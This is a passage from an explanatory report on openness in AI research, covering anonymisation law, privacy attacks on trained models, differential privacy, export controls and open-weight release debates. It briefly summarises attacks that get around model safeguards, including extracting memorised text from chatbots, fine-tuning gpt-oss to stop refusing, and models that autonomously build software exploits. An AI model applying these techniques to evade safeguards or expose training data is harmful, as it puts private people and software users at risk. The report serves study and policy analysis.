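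These opinions about a professional norm fit the European principle well for methods and results, which respondents thought researchers should withhold only for a very strong reason, if at all. They fit Horizon Europe's rules less well, because respondents rated code slightly above data, whereas the programme requires grant holders to open data by default but only encourages them to open code. The survey is too old to show what researchers think now that many companies release powerful open-weight models.

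When sharing their own data, Zhang and colleagues withheld individual answers because people in such a small field might be recognisable. They published detailed breakdowns by group instead.

### A sharing plan for the sepsis model

Suppose the sepsis team has a Horizon Europe grant with no special conditions, and a company will pay for clinical trials in return for a commercial licence. The team could share its work as follows.

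| Part | How the team shares it | Reason for any restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | An article, free to read from the day of publication | None needed |
| Method | A full description with all training settings | None needed |
| Training code | An open licence, with invented records so that others can run it | None needed |
| Training data | A public catalogue entry; approved researchers analyse the records in a secure environment | People could recognise patients even without names |
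| Weights | Approved hospitals and researchers may download them for non-commercial testing | The weights might reveal records, and a hospital might treat patients with an unapproved model |
| Evaluation results | Each patient's risk score and outcome, with no other details; totals for subgroups, with very small ones merged | Results for a very small subgroup could identify someone |
| Test records | An outside evaluator runs other teams' models on them in the secure environment | The records describe patients, and publication would let developers train on the answers |

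The team must justify the restriction on the data in its data management plan, but sharing the code and weights is its own choice.

How to share the weights is the most difficult decision. An interface would give the team more control, but other hospitals would have to send it their patients' records, as they would if the weights stayed in the secure environment. Letting hospitals download the weights avoids this, but the team cannot reliably recall a copy, so it should first test whether the weights reveal any records from the training data. If they do, it should retrain the model or keep the weights closed. The company's investment is a reason to forbid commercial use, but not to refuse a hospital that only wants to test the model.

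The team should review the restriction on sharing the weights when regulators decide whether to approve the model. Approval would largely remove the worry about hospitals using an untested product. The team would then need a different reason to keep access controlled, such as evidence that the weights could still expose patients' data or that open release would still undermine the company's plans.

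## Sensitive data and the models trained on it

The sepsis team restricts both its patient records and its model weights because someone might learn about a patient from them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, determines when that possibility becomes a legal obstacle. Unlike the openness rule, it binds companies as well as grant holders, so even a company without public funding needs a legal basis to publish data about patients.

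### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies the person.

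Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names, with the key to the codes stored separately. For example, a hospital might give each patient a number and lock away the list matching numbers to names. The records are still personal data for the hospital, because it can use the list to identify any patient.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to anyone identifiable. The EDPB says the chance of identification must be "insignificant" for every person in the dataset, though it need not be zero. If ten patients out of 10,000 remain identifiable, researchers must treat the whole file as personal data unless they handle those ten records separately.

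### Why removing names is not enough

In the 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of state employees with the names removed. The records still included each patient's postal code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge, which listed the same three facts next to names, and used it to find the records of the state's governor, William Weld.

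Sweeney later estimated from census figures that these three facts single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle repeated the analysis in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. Even the lower figure is far too high for a hospital that wants to publish its records. So few facts are enough because eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. In a postal area of 10,000 people, about 84% would have a combination that nobody else shared, if birth dates were evenly spread.

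A unique record does not identify anyone by itself, since Sweeney also needed the voter roll. The EDPB therefore uses three criteria. Data meet "No Record Isolation" if no combination of values in them is unique to one person, "No Linkage" if nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere, and "No Inference" if nobody can use the data to work out something specific about an individual that general knowledge would not have revealed. Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail any, the team has to look more closely at whether someone could pick out a patient.

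The sepsis records would almost certainly fail the first criterion, because hundreds of blood tests and heart-rate readings make nearly every patient unique, but they might do better on the second. The EDPB says linkage is unlikely for bodily measurements that change over time and that hospitals collect from many patients, because an outsider would rarely have the same readings. Admission dates are riskier, since a neighbour may remember when the ambulance came. The team could replace them with hours since admission and lose little information useful for predicting sepsis.

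### Who could identify the patients

The same file can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

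The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not the data were personal for Deloitte. The duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them. Similarly, a hospital that plans to share coded records could not keep this from its patients on the ground that the recipient will not know who they are.

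The EDPB applies the ruling to a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts are personal data for the institute only if the institute itself could identify the patients. If it worked on the hospital's instructions instead, the hospital's ability to identify patients would count, and the excerpts would be personal data for both.

Publication is much harder to justify, because neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals could then get the data. The same file can therefore be anonymous inside a research institute but personal data on a public website. This gives the sepsis team a good reason to refuse open access, but it also makes it harder to claim that nobody outside the hospital can have the records.

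The team must consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" when assessing what a recipient could find out. It can ignore a method that is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is illegal. But the EDPB warns that a legal ban means little if the people concerned are likely to ignore it. A promise in a contract does not count as a legal ban, though it can support technical protections. The EDPB also cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change. An access agreement in which researchers promise not to identify patients is therefore useful, but it does not make the records anonymous.

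The EDPB took comments on these draft guidelines until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow the final version.

### The proposed Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not have been personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The proposal resembled the SRB ruling, but the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that it went further. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the supervisor as saying it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". IAPP's *EU member states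 leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the two bodies also objected to letting the Commission decide which pseudonymised data are no longer personal.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would keep the present definition of personal data but clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable. They also want to define scientific research and exempt work that meets the definition from some data protection duties.

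Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. On 27 November the research association Science Europe was still preparing for them. Its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* asks for a definition that includes reproducibility research and does not depend on a project's expected contribution to innovation. This could matter to a team that wants the sepsis records only to check another team's result. Until the law changes, the present definition applies as the Court has interpreted it.

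### Membership inference

Published weights can expose patients even if the records stay closed. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record works out whether the developer used it in training. If the developer trained the model only on patients from an HIV clinic, membership reveals the person's diagnosis, even if the attacker's copy of the record doesn't include it.

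The attack works because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target's. Because they knew which records had gone into each shadow model, they could learn how a model's outputs differ between training records and new ones, then look for the same pattern in the target. With a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, they guessed correctly whether a record had been in the training data more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

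Average accuracy can be misleading, though. Suppose an attacker has records on 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data ("members"). An attack that is right 70% of the time for both members and non-members would flag 70 members and 2,970 non-members, so only about 2% of the people it flagged would be members. A second attack might flag just ten members and ten non-members. Its accuracy would be only about 55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but half of the people it flagged would be members. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore argued in 2021 that researchers should measure how many members an attack finds when it flags almost no non-members.

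The risk seems smaller for large language models, which developers train on enormous datasets, often using each text only a few times. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters. The attacks worked, but under realistic training conditions they scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This should not reassure the sepsis team much, because a small model trained with many passes over a few thousand patients' records is closer to the models Shokri attacked.

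### Extraction of memorised text

A language model can reproduce parts of its training data word for word. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries.

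More recent models have memorised whole books. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported extracting text from the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. They recovered about 96% of the book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without having to get around any safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

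Earlier work by Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage recurs in the training data. A famous novel is close to the worst case, since copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. A patient's record would normally occur once, but hospital notes are a partial exception because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's. A patient who stays for a month may appear in dozens of nearly identical texts. A team should remove these duplicates before training a language model on such notes.

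The sepsis model outputs only a risk score, so nobody could get a patient's record just by prompting it. Membership inference is the more relevant danger if its weights are released. Before releasing them, the team could try this attack on its own model, paying particular attention to patients with rare conditions, because an average over the whole dataset would hide how exposed they are.

### What authorities require

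The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the GDPR's definition of personal data to trained models and cites much of this research. It holds that weights can be personal data even though they are only numbers. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and if someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

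A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The EDPB wants national authorities to decide case by case and to expect documentation from the developer. Authorities may demand more testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. Some models, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never qualify.

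The GDPR restricts the sepsis team's plan to let other hospitals download its weights only if the weights are not anonymous. In that case, sharing them means sharing patients' data, and each hospital would need its own legal basis to hold the weights. The EDPB also expects an organisation that deploys a non-anonymous model to check that the developer trained it lawfully.

In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a stricter rule in 2025 for people who use its controlled-access genomic data. They may train generative models on the data, but they may not share the models or their parameters with anyone not approved for the project, or keep them after the project closes. The NIH was concerned that such models might reveal the data. The rule is part of the terms on which researchers receive the data, so it does not apply to a European team using its own records.

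The NIH's approach is simpler to enforce because it depends on what data went into a model, not on what an attacker could extract. But it can restrict a model that reveals no sensitive data. The EDPB's approach avoids that but requires a difficult test, and a model that passes may later fail if someone invents a better attack. The NIH's stricter rule is easier to defend for genomes, since people cannot change their genes and share many of them with relatives who never agreed to take part.

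The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, will let researchers apply for health records they could not otherwise get. A national body will review each application and issue permits. It will provide anonymised data by default, and pseudonymised data only if the applicant explains why anonymised data would not be enough. Researchers will work in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal results. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

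The regulation lists algorithm training as a permitted purpose. Only non-personal results may leave the environment, so a team could presumably take out a model it trained only if the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test. The regulation also forbids users to re-identify patients. A text from the Digital Omnibus negotiations, in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), cites that ban as an example of a legal prohibition on re-identification. The EDPB gives such a ban more weight than a contractual promise.

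### Differential privacy

A model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to future ones. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, offers a mathematical guarantee against any attack, including unknown ones. It makes the published result almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one patient's record. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as computing a statistic or training a model. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

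Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, so the result cannot depend on the data and is useless. The number δ (delta) allows for a small failure of the guarantee and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. With 100,000 patients and a δ of 0.00001, a procedure that published each record with that probability would satisfy the definition, although it would expose one patient on average.

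Suppose, for example, that the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients had sepsis. One patient can change the count by at most one, so the hospital can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average error of 1/ε, which makes large errors exponentially less likely than small ones. The published count is off by an average of one at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters for a count of 2,000, but it would make a count of four for a rare complication meaningless.

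Epsilon also limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a person is in the data. If δ is zero, a result can multiply the attacker's odds that the person is in the data by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50%, or odds of one to one, can reach odds of at most 2.72 to one, or 73%.

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Highest confidence from 50% | Highest confidence from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
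| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow an attacker to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty. Real attacks usually learn much less than the limit allows, so a model with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack. But the team would then be relying on the weakness of known attacks rather than on the guarantee. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, ten separate statistics released at ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.

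To train a model this way, developers limit how much each example can change the weights at each step and add noise to the change. This makes the model less accurate. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google trained models to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3% without privacy protection. With δ set to 0.00001, it was 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

Language models lose more of their usefulness. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorised text, but it judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) rather than each person, so a fact that recurs in many documents has less protection. A hospital would need to define the guarantee per patient, since one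 patient may have hundreds of entries.

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. A less accurate sepsis model may miss patients who then die, and those patients may disproportionately come from minorities. Differential privacy is therefore not necessarily milder than controlling access, and the team might do better to train an accurate model and restrict who can use it.

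The guarantee also does not prevent inferences about people from general patterns. If the model shows that a certain blood result predicts sepsis, a doctor can apply this to a patient who was never in the data. The EDPB's draft guidelines also distinguish such inferences from those that rely on a person's own record. One way to tell them apart is to remove the record, produce the data again and see whether the inference still works. If it works equally well, it comes from information about the population. Differential privacy limits how much the results with and without a record can differ, whichever record is removed.

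### Synthetic data and secure environments

Synthetic data are records that a model generates to resemble real ones. A team can publish them openly so that outsiders can learn the format and test their software. But a generator trained on patient records can memorise them, like any other model. In 2022 Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso compared synthetic data with older anonymisation methods and found that synthetic data balanced privacy and usefulness no better. Unusual patients were the hardest to protect. When they were protected, the data also lost the patterns that made them useful, and the researchers could not predict which patterns would remain.

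A secure environment costs more than synthetic data, but it lets outsiders check the sepsis team's result on the real records. The two approaches also work well together, because researchers can write their code on their own computers using synthetic records, and the hospital can then run it on the real ones. The synthetic records do not need to be very realistic for this, so they are easier to keep safe.

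A team should not offer synthetic data as a full substitute for access to the records unless it has shown that the synthetic data can reproduce the original findings. Even then, an outsider could not use the synthetic data to find errors in the records that the generator did not reproduce.

### Stating the conditions in the metadata

Outsiders can use these arrangements only if they know about them. Annalisa Landi and colleagues addressed this problem in *The "A" of FAIR* (2020), an article on how health researchers can follow the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". They proposed that every health dataset have public metadata describing the type of data and the conditions of access, including the data protection and ethical requirements an applicant must meet.

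For the sepsis records, such an entry might state that patients agreed to non-commercial research on infections, that applicants need approval from an ethics committee, and that the analysis must run on the hospital's server. A researcher could then quickly see whether to apply. If the conditions are in a standard, machine-readable form, software could search thousands of datasets for those that permit a given use.

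Landi's proposal is not legally binding. Horizon Europe requires metadata on matters such as the licence and any embargo, but a grant holder could comply without describing the application process in this much detail. The proposal also makes weak justifications easier to spot. A team that writes "available on request" commits to almost nothing. If the team states its conditions, an applicant who meets them has grounds to complain about a refusal, though the team could still leave the application unanswered.

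### Data about communities

Anonymising data does not always prevent harm, because a finding can affect a whole group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, which many donors said they had never agreed to. Anonymising the samples would not have solved the problem, because the later studies made claims about the Havasupai as a people. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the remaining blood.

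The CARE principles address such cases. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published them in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the most demanding, because it gives Indigenous peoples a say over data about their communities, lands and cultures even if nobody can identify an individual from the data. The principles are a professional norm, and the GDPR contains nothing equivalent for groups.

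Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to AI. It collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori and used them to train speech recognition for the language. It does not release the recordings openly, because it fears that large companies would use them to sell the language back to its speakers. Instead it licenses them for uses that benefit Māori. The restriction keeps some researchers out, but many speakers might never have contributed to an open dataset.

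It can be difficult to decide who should exercise collective authority. A tribal council may not represent all members, and a community's leaders could block research that would embarrass them. Deferring to a recognised body seems reasonable where one exists and researchers have a history of misusing the community's data. A government ministry that said it spoke for a community in order to suppress unwelcome statistics would have a much weaker claim. A grant holder can accommodate CARE under "any other constraints", but should still publish metadata that name the recognised body and explain how to approach it.

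Data may even be sensitive without describing people at all, as with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, where the concern is misuse.

### Privacy as an excuse

Sceptics object that researchers cite privacy because few people dare to argue with it. Hospitals have an incentive to refuse even legitimate requests for records, because a leak brings fines and bad press while a refusal usually has no consequences. Privacy is also a convenient justification for teams that want to protect a product or avoid scrutiny.

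The objection is a fair warning, but it does not show that a particular claim is false. It is better to ask which less restrictive measures the team tried before it withheld each component.

| Claim | What the team should rule out first |
|---|---|
| The code would expose patients | Removing any records left in it and adding invented ones for testing |
| The records cannot be open | Dropping unneeded fields, replacing exact dates and ages, or publishing only safe parts |
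| No outsider can use the records | A secure environment, or running outsiders' code and returning checked results |
| The weights might reveal records | Attacking the model to measure the risk, retraining it with more protection, or allowing only queries |
| Results would identify someone | Merging small groups or adding noise to the counts |
| Patients never agreed to sharing | Asking them, or finding out whether the law provides another basis |

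Some of these measures will fail. Hospitals cannot ask patients who have died for consent, and removing the date of birth does not make a genome anonymous. A team can say which measures it tried and why they were not enough. If it has never tested whether its model's weights reveal records, it has shown only that leakage is possible. That falls short of the Court's standard for official documents, which, applied by analogy, requires reasonably foreseeable harm.

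The team may also have created the obstacle itself. If it asked patients to consent only to its own study, it can later say truthfully that they did not agree to sharing. A funder can prevent this by asking about the consent form when the project starts, while the team can still change it.

A small hospital may not be able to afford secure servers and staff to check results. That can be a good reason to keep records closed for now, but the hospital should state in its data management plan that the obstacle is cost rather than privacy, because a funder or a larger hospital might be able to provide the server.

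## Dual-use research and models that could cause serious harm

Unlike the sepsis team, which worries about what outsiders might learn from its work, the water-treatment team worries that they might misuse its model. Researchers call work like the water-treatment team's "dual-use", but export lawyers and biologists mean different things by the term. A team that confuses the two meanings may overlook a legal duty.

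### Export law, biology and information hazards

The EU's 2021 export control regulation defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Anyone who sends a listed item out of the EU needs a licence, including a university or a company without public funding. The list has no general entry for AI models, but it includes software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. The water team's model could fall under that entry if the team designed it to produce working attacks and not just to point out flaws.

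Biologists use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". A 2012 US policy defined it as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. It applied to institutions with federal funding, whether or not the research had a military use. The government broadened the policy in 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement.

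The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The term has no legal force, but it covers dangers that no official list mentions, including the danger of revealing that something is possible. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was arguably an information hazard, since it seems to have drawn the attention of some people who wanted to misuse the model.

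All three ideas came up in a dispute over bird flu. By 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked journals to leave out details of this and similar work, then changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the article to *Science* in the United States, and he applied for one under protest. The government granted it, and the article appeared in 2012. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether scientists need a licence to publish.

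### What export rules mean for a researcher about to publish

EU export law exempts technology that is "in the public domain" or is "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The water team would struggle to meet that definition because it built its model for a practical task. In the Fouchier case, the Dutch authorities also held that the public-domain exemption covers information that is already public, not the act of making it public. Other countries' authorities may disagree, so a European team whose work might be on the list should ask its national export office before posting anything online.

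American law is much friendlier to publication. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the Export Administration Regulations once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Research that its authors intend to publish is exempt even before it appears. According to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, this is true even if no journal ever accepts the article. Some encryption software is an exception.

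However, a team that restricts its results out of caution can lose its exemption from export controls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its researchers, in *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, that they qualify only if they intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on publication or on who may take part. Under a note in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results can come back under export control if the researchers decide to restrict them. Sharing them with a foreign colleague may then count as a "deemed export", even if the colleague works in the same building.

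An American version of the water team would probably need no licence to post its weights for anyone to download, but it might need one to share them with five vetted engineers from abroad who agree to keep them private. The law therefore puts the heavier burden on the safer option. This is partly reasonable, because a licence cannot restrict access to something everyone already has, and American law strongly protects publication. But it means that a team cannot cite the exemption for public release as evidence that its release is safe.

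The same gap applies to AI models in general. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have created an export category for the weights of advanced models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the rule's licensing requirements did not cover open-weight models because nobody can contain a file after publication. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

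### The export order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict models whose weights had never left their developer's control. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public through its own service. It had built the model on Mythos 5, which had stronger cybersecurity abilities. Reddie recounts that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, wherever they were, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access.

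Two weeks later the government let trusted partners on a list use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In return, Anthropic had promised to search for security problems and fix them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models.

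The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not the weights or source code. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a rival might train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules already exempt compiled programs from the ban on deemed exports, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if BIS now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect many more than one or two developers.

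However the courts rule on it, the order shows how little control users have over a hosted model. Anthropic could switch off a model almost overnight when officials thought it dangerous, even for customers who had done nothing wrong. Open-model advocates have long warned that customers could lose access this way.

### The argument over open weights, 2023 to 2024

Researchers had argued for years about whether developers should ever withhold model weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the case for withholding them. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see how they use it nor recall it. They also challenged the comparison with ordinary open-source software, which tends to become safer because outsiders report bugs and users install the fixes. A dangerous ability in a model is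 much harder to fix than a bug, and an attacker who already has a copy will not install the update.

Seger and colleagues accepted that openness brings large benefits and thought developers should publish the weights of most models. Their argument concerned a small class of highly capable models that they expected soon. For those, they proposed other ways to get some of the same benefits, such as giving vetted researchers access and giving the public more say over how companies develop AI.

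Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics had rarely shown what open models add to existing dangers. They asked anyone who claims a risk to work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of the added risk.
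5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A language model can write such an email, but so can most criminals. Getting past spam filters and browser warnings is harder, and an open model may not help much with that. Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps in assessing the risk. A study might show that a model answers a dangerous question about biology, for example, without checking whether a web search would have done as well. Fake sexual images were an exception, since open image generators had clearly made them easier to produce.

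They concluded that the evidence was missing, without claiming that the risk was small. Most of the co-authors were academics, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which had a stake in open models. The framework is sound regardless of who proposed it, and it resembles the second of the six premises set out earlier for the water team.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took a similar view in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against agreed thresholds, and act if the risk became serious. This approach works well if danger grows gradually, but if the first clear evidence comes from a model that is already public, the government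 can only restrict later models.

Assessing marginal risk can also understate the total risk when each developer compares its model only with those already released. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that makes a particular attack 10% more likely to succeed than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have made the attack about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Developers should therefore also compare their models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these releases.

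### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, and published a study of how a malicious user might modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, whereas most safety tests examine a model with its safeguards in place. They first trained the larger version to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it further on relevant tasks and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which players break into practice systems.

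OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and the best open-weight models from other developers. The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. It was somewhat better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the weights.

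This was a better test than asking whether the model refuses bad requests, because it measured the model in the condition an attacker would use it in. It also looked for a specific harm and compared the result with what people could already get. OpenAI had outside experts review the method and made some of the changes they suggested.

The study supports the release less firmly than it may seem to, though. It measured the harmful capabilities that OpenAI's own researchers could get out of the model in 2025. Later training methods or better tools might get more out of it, and people will be able to download gpt-oss for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Although gpt-oss was weaker than o3, OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and close their accounts, so a weaker model that nobody monitors might still be more dangerous. The argument for release therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement that even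 o3 fell below the threshold. OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had written, and it wanted to release gpt-oss.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell. The model could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. Chmura (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that such a model would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. This is especially dangerous for organisations that are slow to install updates, which probably include many water plant operators.

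Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic write that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They justify the restriction as a way to give defenders a head start, since Anthropic expected other developers to catch up.

This justification for withholding is better than most because the harm is specified, the restriction is milder than full closure and the argument does not depend on lasting secrecy. Its weak point is the choice of defenders, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program needs to find its flaws as much as a large company does but is less likely to have a place in such a programme. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the figure of 10,000 overstates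 how much safer the software had become.

### GLM-5.3

The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them almost without limit.

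Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the training worked better than planned. But a developer that trains a model on hacking should expect it to improve, and should plan how to release the model before training starts.

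In September Anthropic published its tests of the model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives figures for two of them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full takeover of programs from open-source projects | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

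These differences are small enough to be chance. On the second test, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, so GLM-5.3's 4% may mark the start of a new ability, though it still failed nearly every task. An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

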